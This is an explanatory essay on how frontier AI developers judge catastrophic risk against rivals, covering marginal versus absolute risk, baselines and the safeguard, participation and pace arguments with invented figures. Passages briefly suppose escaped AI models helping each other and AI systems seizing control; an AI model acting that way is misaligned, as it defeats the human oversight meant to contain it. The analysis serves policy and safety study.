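# Judging a frontier AI developer's risk against what its rivals would build

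## What it means to judge a developer's risk against its rivals

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general AI models. Their models could help someone carry out a large cyberattack or make a biological weapon, so the companies have to decide how much risk to accept. Some base that decision partly on their rivals. On this reasoning, the risk a developer creates is acceptable if its rivals have already created as much, or would do so if the developer held back.

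Suppose a developer tests a new model before release and finds that it can break into well-defended computer networks with little human help. At that level, the developer's own policy requires filters that refuse dangerous requests, access for vetted customers only, and tight security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run). These protections cost money and turn customers away. A rival already sells a similar model with weaker protection, and an attacker the first developer refuses can use that one instead. May the developer drop some of its own protections?

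The case is invented, but it is based on real developments. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in the company's policy. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted at least six companies whose policies refer, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models as a point of comparison, in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

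### Who decides

The developer mostly judges its own risk, under its safety framework. This is the policy it publishes on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) gives the purpose of such policies as keeping risks "to an acceptable level", which leaves open who decides what is acceptable.

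In practice, a company decides nearly everything about how its own risk is judged. It picks the dangers it will test for, and most companies choose weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and advanced autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It sets the capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards, such as OpenAI's "Critical" cyber level. It also chooses the safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests for working attack code. The same report found that developers define their thresholds differently and test at different intervals, so two companies with equally dangerous models may reach different verdicts.

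*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) holds that a framework should define the maximum risk a provider will accept, with a safety margin, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A company that met this standard would be easier to hold to its commitments, but it would still set the maximum itself and could change it later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was redrafting the Preparedness Framework just as Astra neared the critical cyber level. She also put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent of compute. A revision can tighten the rules as well as loosen them, but overhead that large shows why a developer might compare itself with a rival that uses less compute for monitoring.

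American law has begun to affect these choices, mostly by holding companies to what they have written. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that there are roughly five to eight of them. The law does not prescribe standards or methods for the framework, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted, but a company must follow the methods it sets out and publish the new version if it changes them.

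The rest of the United States has less regulation in place in late 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Congress is considering several bipartisan bills but has passed none. The accord on AI that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry's "self-policing", as the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

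Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported in November that a panel convened by California's governor wants the state, rather than the companies, to set the minimum standards. The panel also recommends letting officials order a dangerous model shut down. These are still only recommendations, and legislators could not introduce bills until 7 December, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

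So the developer in the example will largely answer its own question.

### Absolute, marginal and total risk

The answer depends on how the developer states the risk. Suppose analysts could estimate the chance that someone will use one of the two companies' models in a catastrophic cyberattack within a year. The figures below are made up, and no one can estimate such chances nearly this precisely.

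| Models on sale | Chance of catastrophe within a year |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
| The rival's, weakly guarded | 3.0% |
| The rival's, weakly guarded, and the developer's, strongly guarded | 3.0% |
| Both, weakly guarded | 3.2% |

Absolute risk is the full risk, rather than a difference from some baseline. If both models are on sale with weak safeguards and attackers split evenly between them, the absolute risk from the developer's model is 1.6 percent, which is the chance of a catastrophe in which that model plays a part. Total risk is the absolute risk from all developers together, here 3.2 percent.

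A baseline is the state of the world that a risk is compared with. The developer in the example would naturally choose the world in which only the rival's model is on sale, where the chance is 3.0 percent. Marginal risk is the risk with a given model or action minus the risk in the baseline. For a weakly guarded release, it is 0.2 percentage points.

Both 1.6 percent and 0.2 points correctly describe the same release. The difference between them is the attacks that would have happened anyway with the rival's model. A developer can truthfully quote the smaller figure, but that figure depends on the rival's model being available. Compared with a world with neither model, the same weakly guarded release would add about 3 points, since the two models are very similar. Developers therefore have to say whether the baseline includes the AI models already available, a choice that *Distinguishing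 Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls critical.

Williams and colleagues call it sensible in general to measure risk as a difference. Catastrophes are rare, they depend heavily on circumstances, and there is little evidence from which to compute their absolute probability, but a comparison can be informative even when both absolute figures are uncertain. Where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattack, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) usually favors a limit on the increase that AI causes. Where AI creates a new danger, such as a system that escapes human control, there is no earlier level of risk to subtract.

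The same paper warns against stating the increase as a proportion, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the table, the increase from 3.0 to 3.2 percent is a rise of about a fifteenth. That sounds slight, but how much it matters depends on how many people a catastrophe would kill.

### Accepting an option

The idea that a risk is acceptable only by comparison is much older than the AI industry. In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) asked how a society could decide that a hazardous technology is safe enough. Fischhoff and others published a book on the subject, *Acceptable risk*, in 1981. They started from the premise that such problems are decisions, and so involve a choice between alternatives. People accept an option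 along with its risk, costs and benefits, rather than accepting the risk in isolation. The 1980 study therefore concluded that no single all-purpose number can express acceptable risk for a society.

A patient may sensibly agree to an operation that kills 2 percent of those who undergo it if the untreated disease kills 10 percent. If someone then discovers a harmless pill that works as well, the operation becomes a foolish choice because the alternatives have changed, even though the surgeon is no worse and the risk of death is still 2 percent.

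Whoever draws up that list therefore makes much of the decision. Fischhoff and colleagues wrote that how a problem is defined, including which options and consequences people consider, is the controlling factor in many of these decisions. They also called the choice of method political, since it carries "a distinct message about who should rule and what should matter".

In the table, if the developer can only choose between releasing with weak safeguards and releasing with strong ones, weak safeguards add 0.2 percentage points of risk and save the company money. Some would call that a fair trade. Weak safeguards look much worse if the options also include both companies using strong safeguards, because the comparison is then between a risk of 3.2 percent and one close to zero. The developer can't choose that option alone, but the two companies could agree to it, or a government with authority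 over both could impose it. The alternatives therefore depend on who is choosing, and the best risk available to one company may still be very bad for the public that bears it.

Comparison with rivals also resembles what Fischhoff and colleagues called bootstrapping, which means searching history for precedents to guide new decisions. By this reasoning, if people have long lived with a certain danger from dams, a similar danger from a new technology may be tolerable. A rival's model is a poor precedent because it may have been on sale for only a few weeks, so the public has had little chance to learn how dangerous it is and decide whether it can live with that danger.

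### Rivals as an alternative

Comparing a developer with its rivals is different from comparing an operation with the disease it treats, because rivals choose how dangerous their systems will be and respond to whether the developer builds its own.

A developer doesn't choose what its rivals do. When it puts "the rival sells a weakly guarded model" on its list, it is forecasting someone else's conduct, often from outside and with little information. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, at some competitive disadvantage, and complained that it must make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

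Such forecasts also become outdated. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in the main training run of the company's next flagship model. He said the company wanted stronger safeguards first and did not attribute the delay to any incident. Any competitor that had cited Anthropic's expected schedule in October to justify rushing would have relied on a wrong date. A few hours after the announcement, OpenAI's leaders published proposals to limit how far AI systems may exceed human ability. The timing does not prove that one statement prompted the other, and OpenAI may well have had its text ready.

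Rivals may also respond to what the developer does, which is the deeper difficulty, because it spoils the subtraction that produced the figure of 0.2 points. Write *R*(*d*, *r*) for total risk when the developer does *d* and the rival does *r*. The developer worked out

*R*(weak, *r*) − *R*(strong, *r*) = 3.2 − 3.0 = 0.2,

with the rival's conduct *r* the same on both sides. If the rival watches the developer, *r* differs between the two sides, and the developer should have worked out

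*R*(weak, *r* after weak) − *R*(strong, *r* after strong).

Suppose that if the developer weakened its safeguards, the rival would remove the few it has left, and total risk would be 5 percent. If the developer kept strong safeguards, the rival would improve its own, and total risk would be 2 percent. The developer's choice then changes total risk by 3 percentage points, fifteen times what it supposed. The rival's response could also have the opposite effect. Strict safeguards might send customers to the careless rival, which would then earn more and build faster, raising total risk. Without some evidence about how rivals behave, the developer cannot know whether its estimate of the risk added by weaker safeguards is too high or too low.

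*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how, when several companies reason this way, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Their forecasts would then come true, and each company could cite the result as proof that it had judged its competitors correctly.

Other industries rarely accept such a comparison. Nuclear energy and transport use marginal risk routinely, but Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline lower its safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers. They see a partial parallel in biology, where one more laboratory working with a virus may add relatively little risk if several already do. But those laboratories work under strict outside oversight, and a new one does not decide alone whether to join them.

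### What the reasoning leaves open

If acceptability depends on the alternatives, the developer must say which alternatives it means. It could compare its model with a world that has no such AI, with last year's models, or with what its rivals sell today. In the example, the answer ranges from 0.2 to 3 points depending on which baseline it uses.

The rival can do the same calculation. If it takes the developer's weakly guarded model as given, its own model adds only 0.2 percentage points, so each company can call its contribution small even though the two together account for all of the 3.2 percent. The arithmetic would work the same way if the figures were ten times larger. This leaves open whether there is some level of total risk at which "my rivals would do it anyway" stops being a reason, and if so, what sets that level.

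It also matters which developers may rely on this reasoning. It sounds most persuasive from a company that really is more careful than its rivals, but a careless company can make the same argument. Outsiders who cannot inspect either company's safeguards have trouble telling the two apart. Several developers may each sincerely believe that they are the careful one.

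## The argument step by step, in its three forms

Developers use the comparison with rivals to defend weakening a model's safeguards, building frontier models in the first place, and carrying on when others have not agreed to pause. One company may make all three arguments, but they rest on different premises and can fail separately. Some premises are factual claims and others are predictions about how rivals will behave. Every version also needs a moral premise, because facts about risk alone don't determine what a developer is morally permitted to do.

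### The safeguard argument

The developer in the earlier example wanted to drop some protections because a rival already sold a similar model with weaker ones. That is the safeguard argument. Written out in full, it runs:

1. A rival has released a model about as dangerous as the developer's. (Factual)
2. The rival's safeguards are weaker. (Factual)
3. People whom the developer's safeguards stop can and do use the rival's model instead, so those safeguards prevent almost no harm. (Factual)
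4. The rival will keep its model on sale, weakly guarded, whatever the developer does. (Prediction about the rival)
5. A developer may drop a precaution that prevents almost no harm. (Moral)

Therefore the developer may relax its safeguards.

Williams and colleagues found versions of this reasoning in the policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had in force in 2025. OpenAI held that a dangerous rival model without comparable safeguards would limit how far its own safeguards could reduce risk, and Anthropic held that the increase in risk attributable to it would be small. "Almost no harm" and "small" look factual but are partly moral terms, because someone has to decide whether an extra chance of catastrophe, such as the 0.2 percentage points in the earlier example, is too little to matter.

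Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows the company to weigh its own risks against those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable involves an easily overlooked prediction that rivals will not fix their models and that no government will make them do so.

The company that judges these premises also saves money if they are true. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund similarly argue that a developer that promises to pause, but keeps an exception for when rivals are careless, would have an incentive to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

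### The participation argument

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it was founded in the belief that AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution, and without confidence that this would go well. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, explains why it builds AI anyway. Anthropic calls its work a "calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming anyway, companies that put safety first should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to those that don't.

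This is the participation argument, and the full version needs more than that answer contains:

1. Other companies will build powerful AI whether or not the careful developer does. (Prediction about rivals)
2. The careful developer's models carry less risk than its rivals' models. (Factual)
3. Rivals will build less, or take more care, if the careful developer takes part than if it stays out. (Prediction about rivals)
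4. This improvement outweighs the risk that the careful developer itself adds. (Partly factual, partly a prediction)
5. A developer may create a risk of catastrophe if total risk is lower as a result. (Moral)

Therefore the careful developer may build frontier models.

Anthropic's answer covers the first two premises. It supports the claim that rivals will build less with the image of ceding ground, which treats the frontier as land that one company can hold only by keeping another off it. The AI industry may not work like that. A new laboratory can add a frontier model without removing anyone else's, and its success may attract investors who then also fund its competitors.

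### The pace argument

A developer already at the frontier can argue that stopping would do harm. Anthropic gave this reason in February 2026 for rewriting its policy and dropping its commitment to keep the absolute risk of its own models at an acceptable level regardless of what others did. If one company paused to add protections and others continued without them, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

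1. The developer cannot make its next models safe enough without pausing. (Factual)
2. Less careful rivals will carry on, or speed up, while it pauses. (Prediction about rivals)
3. The pause will not persuade rivals or governments to act. (Prediction about rivals and governments)
4. A developer that falls behind will lose its power to make other companies' models safer, through research, example or advocacy. (Prediction about rivals)
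5. Rivals' risk will therefore rise by more than the risk that the pause avoids. (Prediction about rivals)
6. A developer need not pause if pausing would raise total risk. (Moral)

Therefore the developer need not pause alone.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite he led at Anthropic, Karnofsky (2026) gives reasons for most of these. He saw no plausible way to protect model weights from state-backed thieves within about two years without pausing development or slowing it almost as much. He believes some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a lone pause as an opportunity, and that announcing one in the current political climate would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He also thinks a company can propose a slowdown more persuasively if it is winning. He accepts that a lone pause could become the right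 choice, but has little confidence that anyone could specify the circumstances in advance.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed an older version of the argument, which Karnofsky quotes. It would let a developer continue only after trying every other way to prevent the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would also have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky would now tone down the language, because he expects a long period in which a company can neither show that the risk is low nor convince outsiders that it is high.

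Some statements that sound like the pace argument are weaker. According to a commentary from Fudan University, Anthropic's June 2026 report concluded that a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less than a coordinated one. That may well be true, but such a pause could still lower total risk a little, and the pace argument needs the stronger claim that a lone pause makes things worse. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as doubting that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is also weaker than the pace argument, because a company that cared only about market share could say the same.

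The argument also gives no reason to oppose a joint pause. Karnofsky writes that he would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide slowdown looked possible. But he denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. His reason is that some rivals would see an opportunity if one company paused alone. That is also true in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player benefits when only the other side holds back. The companies' situation would differ from a prisoner's dilemma if some rivals preferred racing even to a joint pause, and he does not show that they do.

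Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) took the opposite view in July. By then Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was saying that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, an enforceable agreement would benefit all of them, and the pace argument becomes a reason to seek one.

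### Safer than rivals, or safer for the world

Each argument compares total risk under two choices, and the participation argument shows the comparison most clearly. Write *R*(in) for total risk if the careful developer takes part and *R*(out) for total risk if it stays out. Taking part lowers total risk only if

*R*(in) < *R*(out).

Suppose there are two rivals. Let *p* be the chance that each causes a catastrophe if the careful developer stays out, *q* the chance that each does so if it takes part, and *e* the careful developer's own chance. Suppose also that the risks are independent, so that a catastrophe at one company makes one at another neither more nor less likely. Then

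*R*(out) = 1 − (1 − *p*)²

*R*(in) = 1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *q*)².

Each term in brackets is the chance that one company avoids a catastrophe. Multiplying the terms gives the chance that every company does, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one does not.

Suppose two rivals each have a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that both avoid catastrophe is 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216, so total risk is 7.84 percent. A third developer then enters with a risk of only 1 percent, and the rivals don't change their behavior. The chance that all three avoid catastrophe is 0.9216 × 0.99, or about 0.9124, so total risk rises to about 8.76 percent. The newcomer has a quarter of each rival's risk, but its entry still makes the world more dangerous. Even if its risk were only 0.1 percent, the total would still rise, to about 7.93 percent.

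Entry lowers the total risk only if it changes what the rivals do. If *e* is 1 percent, each rival's risk, *q*, must fall below about 3.52 percent. If only one rival responds, its risk must fall below about 3.03 percent. Driving one rival out of the business would bring the total down to 4.96 percent. But the newcomer could also make its rivals hurry, and if that raised their risk to 4.5 percent each, the total would be 9.7 percent.

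So a developer that proves its models are safer than its rivals' has shown that *e* is less than *p*, but not that *R*(in) is less than *R*(out). To lower total risk, it must displace its rivals or change what they do. Producing safety research that rivals adopt and winning customers from a careless company both lower *q*.

The pace argument reverses the calculation. If the careful developer already in the industry pauses and its rivals don't react, total risk falls from 8.76 to 7.84 percent. The pause raises the total only if it pushes each rival's risk from 4 percent to above about 4.48 percent. That could happen, but a developer that uses the pace argument needs a reason to expect an increase that large, and its rivals' carelessness is not such a reason.

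### When an attacker needs only one model

For some dangers, companies' risks are not independent. Suppose the only threat is one criminal group that wants a model's help with a biological weapon and will try every model on sale. The group has a 4 percent chance of being skilled enough to get past weak safeguards and a 1 percent chance of being skilled enough to get past strong ones. If a model with weak safeguards is on sale, the group has a 4 percent chance of getting help, and adding more models with either kind of safeguard doesn't change that. When companies' risks overlap completely, total risk equals the risk from the model with the weakest safeguards.

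| Developers | Total if risks are independent | Total if risks fully overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Two rivals at 4% | 7.84% | 4% |
| Two rivals at 4%, careful developer at 1% | 8.76% | 4% |
| Two rivals at 4%, and the careful developer relaxes its safeguards to 4% | 11.53% | 4% |
| One rival at 4%, careful developer at 1% in place of the other | 4.96% | 4% |
| Both rivals improve to 3%, careful developer at 1% | 6.85% | 3% |

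With full overlap, the safeguard argument is right about harm, because the careful developer can relax its safeguards and the total stays at 4 percent. Overlap doesn't help the participation argument. The careful developer's entry adds no harm, but it only does good if every weakly guarded model improves. If the developer persuaded just one of its two rivals to match its own 1 percent, the total would still be 4 percent. This is a problem for a company that relies on both arguments about the same danger, because the overlap that makes its own safeguards seem pointless also makes its good example nearly useless until the worst rival follows it.

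In the earlier cyberattack example, a second weakly guarded model raised the chance of catastrophe only from 3.0 to 3.2 percent, so the two models' risks overlapped almost fully. Loss of control over an AI system may be closer to the independent case. Williams and colleagues point out that if one risky model carries a 1 percent chance of such an event, two could double it, and that escaped models might help each other, which would push the total above what independent risks would add up to. But companies train their models in similar ways, so a hidden flaw in one may well be present in the others, in which case their risks would partly overlap.

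The participation argument is strongest if the first company to build an AI far beyond human ability decides the outcome for everyone. Total risk is then the average of the companies' risks, weighted by each one's chance of arriving first. With two evenly matched rivals at 4 percent, the total is 4 percent. A third company at 1 percent with an equal chance of winning lowers it to 3 percent, even if the rivals are no more careful than before. Being safer than its rivals is enough for the third company to lower total risk, but only because its chance of winning reduces theirs. If the extra competition pushed each rival's risk above 5.5 percent, total risk would be higher than it was without the third company.

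### What the evidence has to support

A developer that wants to rely on these arguments needs evidence for several claims:

- The rival's model is as dangerous as the developer believes, and its safeguards are weaker.
- People whom one company refuses do switch to another's model, and having both gives them no extra help.
- Rivals would build similar models at about the same speed if the developer stayed out or paused.
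- The developer's presence makes rivals safer by more than the risk it adds, or its absence would make them more dangerous by more than the risk it removes.
- The developer really is more careful than its rivals, on evidence that outsiders can inspect.
- A joint pause or binding rules are not available instead.

The claim that a developer may impose a risk on the public because others would impose a larger one is moral, so evidence of this kind cannot show that it is true.

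## Which baseline: a world without AI, last year's models or today's rivals

A developer that uses any of these arguments has to subtract a baseline from the risk of its new model, and the result depends heavily on which baseline it chooses. Suppose a misuser, meaning someone who tries to use AI to cause serious harm, wants to make a biological weapon. The figures below, again invented, give the chance that one determined attempt succeeds. Each row adds something the misuser can use.

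| What the misuser can use | Chance of success | What the new model adds to this |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools, without modern AI | 2% | 4.5 points |
| The models of 2023 as well | 2.5% | 4 points |
| The developer's previous model as well | 5% | 1.5 points |
| A rival's current model as well | 6% | 0.5 points |
| The developer's new model as well | 6.5% | |

The developer could truthfully report any of the four additions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the example of a limit on how many percentage points the likelihood of a certain harm may rise. If the limit were 1 point, the new model would pass when compared with the rival's model and fail when compared with anything older, so a limit of this kind means little until someone names the baseline.

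### Where the method came from

AI researchers took up marginal risk during a dispute about open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked how much risk such models add "relative to pre-existing technologies, closed models, or other relevant reference points". A closed model is one whose weights the developer does not release. In an earlier policy brief, some of the same researchers had proposed comparing open models with closed ones or with older technologies, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI.

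Their framework has six steps, which an analyst works through separately for each kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Give evidence of what open models add to the risk, in view of those defences.
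5. Judge how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The baseline consists of the existing risk and the existing defences. An analyst who skips them can show that a model gives accurate answers about dangerous pathogens without noticing that Wikipedia does too. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies, on dangers from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, but not that the studies were wrong.

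They then worked through two cases themselves. They found that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. Open models added considerable risk in making fake sexual images, because users could tune a model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone. The cybersecurity finding, from February 2024, assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Now that OpenAI has warned that one of its models might reach its "Critical" cyber level, an analyst would have to recheck both assumptions.

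The framework does not weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the added risk, and it cannot deal with dangers that nobody has thought of, as its creators acknowledge. They also left out scenarios in which AI systems seize control.

Later writers have used the framework more widely without settling how to apply it. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) applied the six steps to AI in web search and noted that they lack exact criteria for the assessment. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) extended the idea from open models to frontier AI in general, and measured what AI adds to traditional methods of attack. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes the work of Kapoor and colleagues as an initial framework. It also says that researchers have yet to work out how to measure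 risk in a way that gives comparable results and shows when risk is building up across the industry.

### Seven baselines

Developers and researchers now use, or could use, at least seven baselines:

- Human experts with ordinary tools. Testers compare the model's results with those of skilled people who have search engines, textbooks and software, but no modern AI.
- A fixed past date, such as 2023. The baseline includes every tool and model that people could get at that date, and nothing later.
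- The developer's previous model, with the safeguards it had.
- The best model now available, meaning the one with the greatest dangerous ability, whichever company made it.
- The least guarded model now available, meaning the one with the weakest safeguards among models able enough to help a misuser.
- The models that rivals are forecast to release by some later date.
- A world in which all developers hold back, so that nobody releases a model as dangerous as the new one.

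Comparing a model with experts measures what it can do, which is only part of the risk. Suppose that a misuser helped by a skilled biologist would succeed 8 percent of the time. The new model is a worse assistant than the biologist, but few biologists would agree to help, and the model still adds 4.5 percentage points to the chance of success for a misuser who knows none. A model could also beat experts in a written test and add little risk, if the hard part of making a weapon is the laboratory work. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack, and added that information might not be the main obstacle. Today's models are far more capable, so those results are weak evidence about them, but the distinction between information and practical skill still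 matters.

A 2023 baseline already includes some AI. Meta tried to restrict who could use its first Llama model, but by March 2023 the weights were effectively public. In the table, the difference between no AI and the 2023 models is half a point, the same amount the new model adds to the rival's figure.

The developer's previous model is a convenient baseline because the company knows it well and can run the same tests on both models. Williams and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's 2024 evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an example. But the weaker the previous model's safeguards were, the less risk the new one appears to add. If poor safeguards on the previous model had already given the misuser a 6.4 percent chance, the new one would add only 0.1 percentage points.

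The relevant figure is what a misuser can actually get out of each model, which depends on ability and safeguards together. Suppose the ablest model on sale would give the misuser a 9 percent chance if it had no safeguards, but its filters hold him to 4 percent. The rival's model in the table is less able but weakly guarded, and gives him 6 percent, so a sensible misuser would choose it. If the developer compared its new model with the ablest one on ability alone, it would conclude that it was adding no risk, since 6.5 percent is less than 9, even though the misuser's best existing option gives him only 6.

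### What developers say they compare with

Jide Alaga and Michael Chen sorted such baselines into two groups in their 2025 workshop paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, also cited as *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the available models that enable the most risk. In the table, the new model adds 4 or 4.5 points to a pre-AI baseline and 0.5 to a post-AI one. The developer's previous model fits neither group well, since it is a modern system but may not be the most dangerous one available.

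Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' frontier safety policies and found that the policies did not consistently specify which kind of baseline they used. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, shows how much the wording varied in 2025. It covers the policies of the Forum's six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Microsoft compared its models with current tools, including open-weight models. Meta asked whether a model enabled "net new" outcomes that existing resources, including other frontier models, could not produce. Amazon looked for help beyond what "publicly available research or existing tools", such as internet search, could provide. Williams and colleagues observe that "existing tools" might include other companies' models. A reader of Amazon's policy therefore could not tell whether the company would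 use a baseline like the 2 percent or the 6 percent in the table.

Anthropic used two baselines in the same policy. It used a fixed 2023 baseline to judge how dangerous a model would be without safeguards, but it could reconsider which safeguards to require if a rival passed the same capability threshold without equivalent ones. On the invented figures, the same model would add 4 points when Anthropic decided whether it was dangerous and 0.5 points when it decided how strongly to protect it. The two decisions can reasonably use different baselines, because a company may want to know how dangerous its model is even if its safeguards would make little difference. But a reader who saw only one of the figures could badly misjudge the risk.

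Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they are using, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and be ready to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. A developer that compares itself only with the newest models would have trouble following the last recommendation, because many small increases in risk can add up without any one of them looking serious. It would also need an estimate of absolute risk or a fixed baseline.

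The Frontier Model Forum sees drawbacks in a fixed baseline too. Such a baseline could handicap a developer whose rivals continue with weaker safeguards, and it doesn't account for changes in the world unrelated to AI. Suppose cheaper laboratory equipment raised the misuser's chance of success without AI from 2 to 3 percent. A developer using a baseline from before the change would wrongly attribute the extra percentage point to AI.

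An analyst could correct for this by updating everything in the baseline except AI. That becomes harder each year because search engines and office software now contain AI, so volunteers with "ordinary tools" may be using it without meaning to. Still, the Forum objects to relying on a fixed baseline alone, which is no reason for a developer to withhold the other rows of the table.

### Cause, decision and permission

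The appropriate baseline depends on what someone wants to find out.

An investigator may want to know what caused the harm. Of 1,000 attempts by misusers with all these models, 65 succeed, and 20 would have succeeded without AI, so AI accounts for 45. Dividing those 45 among the companies is much harder. Without the new model, 60 attempts would still succeed, so its developer can say that it caused only 5. If the new model can do everything the older ones can, 65 attempts would still succeed without the rival's model, so the rival can say that it caused none. The same goes for the older models. Holding each company responsible only for what its own model adds therefore leaves 40 successful attacks that AI made possible but no company is responsible for.

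A developer about to release a model wants to know what its decision will change. It can't return the world to how it was in 2023, so the models its rivals now sell are a much better baseline. But the developer usually has options besides releasing the model with weak safeguards or not releasing it. Kapoor and colleagues allowed for "possibly hypothetical" baselines, such as a more restricted release of the same model, and warned against assuming that the restricted version would be safe. Comparing a weakly guarded release only with no release overlooks this option, which may cost the developer much less than staying out of the market.

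A government deciding what society should permit also decides how much risk the rivals may create, so the risk one company adds to theirs is the wrong thing to measure. The government can instead compare the risk from the whole industry's models with the risk in a world without them, or in a world where all developers hold back.

The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* attacks the developer's comparison from this point of view. It calls marginal risk an excuse to keep building dangerous systems, and gives the example of a laboratory whose poor security creates a 1 percent chance each month of causing a pandemic. If ten other laboratories are equally careless and their risks are independent, those ten together have a 9.6 percent chance of causing a pandemic in a given month, and the first laboratory adds 0.9 percentage points. Its marginal risk is almost as large as its absolute risk, so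 the comparison gives it almost no excuse. The comparison helps a developer most when its model mostly duplicates what others already offer.

A baseline of today's rivals can also make a developer's marginal risk look small when those rivals are extremely dangerous. In *marginal risk is bs*, participants discussed whether one company's marginal risk must be at least a tenth of the total, given that there are only three to ten frontier developers. One participant disputed this with an example of three developers acting independently. The rule fails, for instance, if each of the three has an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The first two together produce a 96 percent chance, and the third adds only 3.2 points, about a thirtieth of the total, because there was only a 4 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe without it.

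Another participant objected that nobody justifies work on advanced AI this way, because those who do it believe they are improving the odds of a good future, which is the participation argument. The reply was that the post addressed the growing official use of marginal risk, not anyone's personal reasons. Even so, a company with good reasons for existing can use a baseline that makes its latest release look safer than it is. In the table, the new release adds only 0.5 points compared with the rival's model, although AI has added 4.5 in all.

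The baseline in which all developers hold back is hard to quantify because it depends on which models companies could still withdraw. A company can switch off a closed model, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. If the rival's model in the table is closed, an agreement to hold back could return the misuser to about 2.5 percent, assuming only the models of 2023 remained in circulation. The new model would then add 4 points. If the rival's model is open-weight, the misuser stays at 6 percent despite any agreement, and the new model adds 0.5 points. Each dangerous open-weight release therefore permanently raises the lowest risk that a later agreement could achieve.

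Comparison with existing products can be strict. European transport regulation uses a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. If AI regulators adopted a similar rule and took the best-guarded model of similar ability as the state of the art, a developer would have to match its most careful rival. The safeguard argument lets the developer compare itself with its least careful rival.

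### Released rivals and forecast rivals

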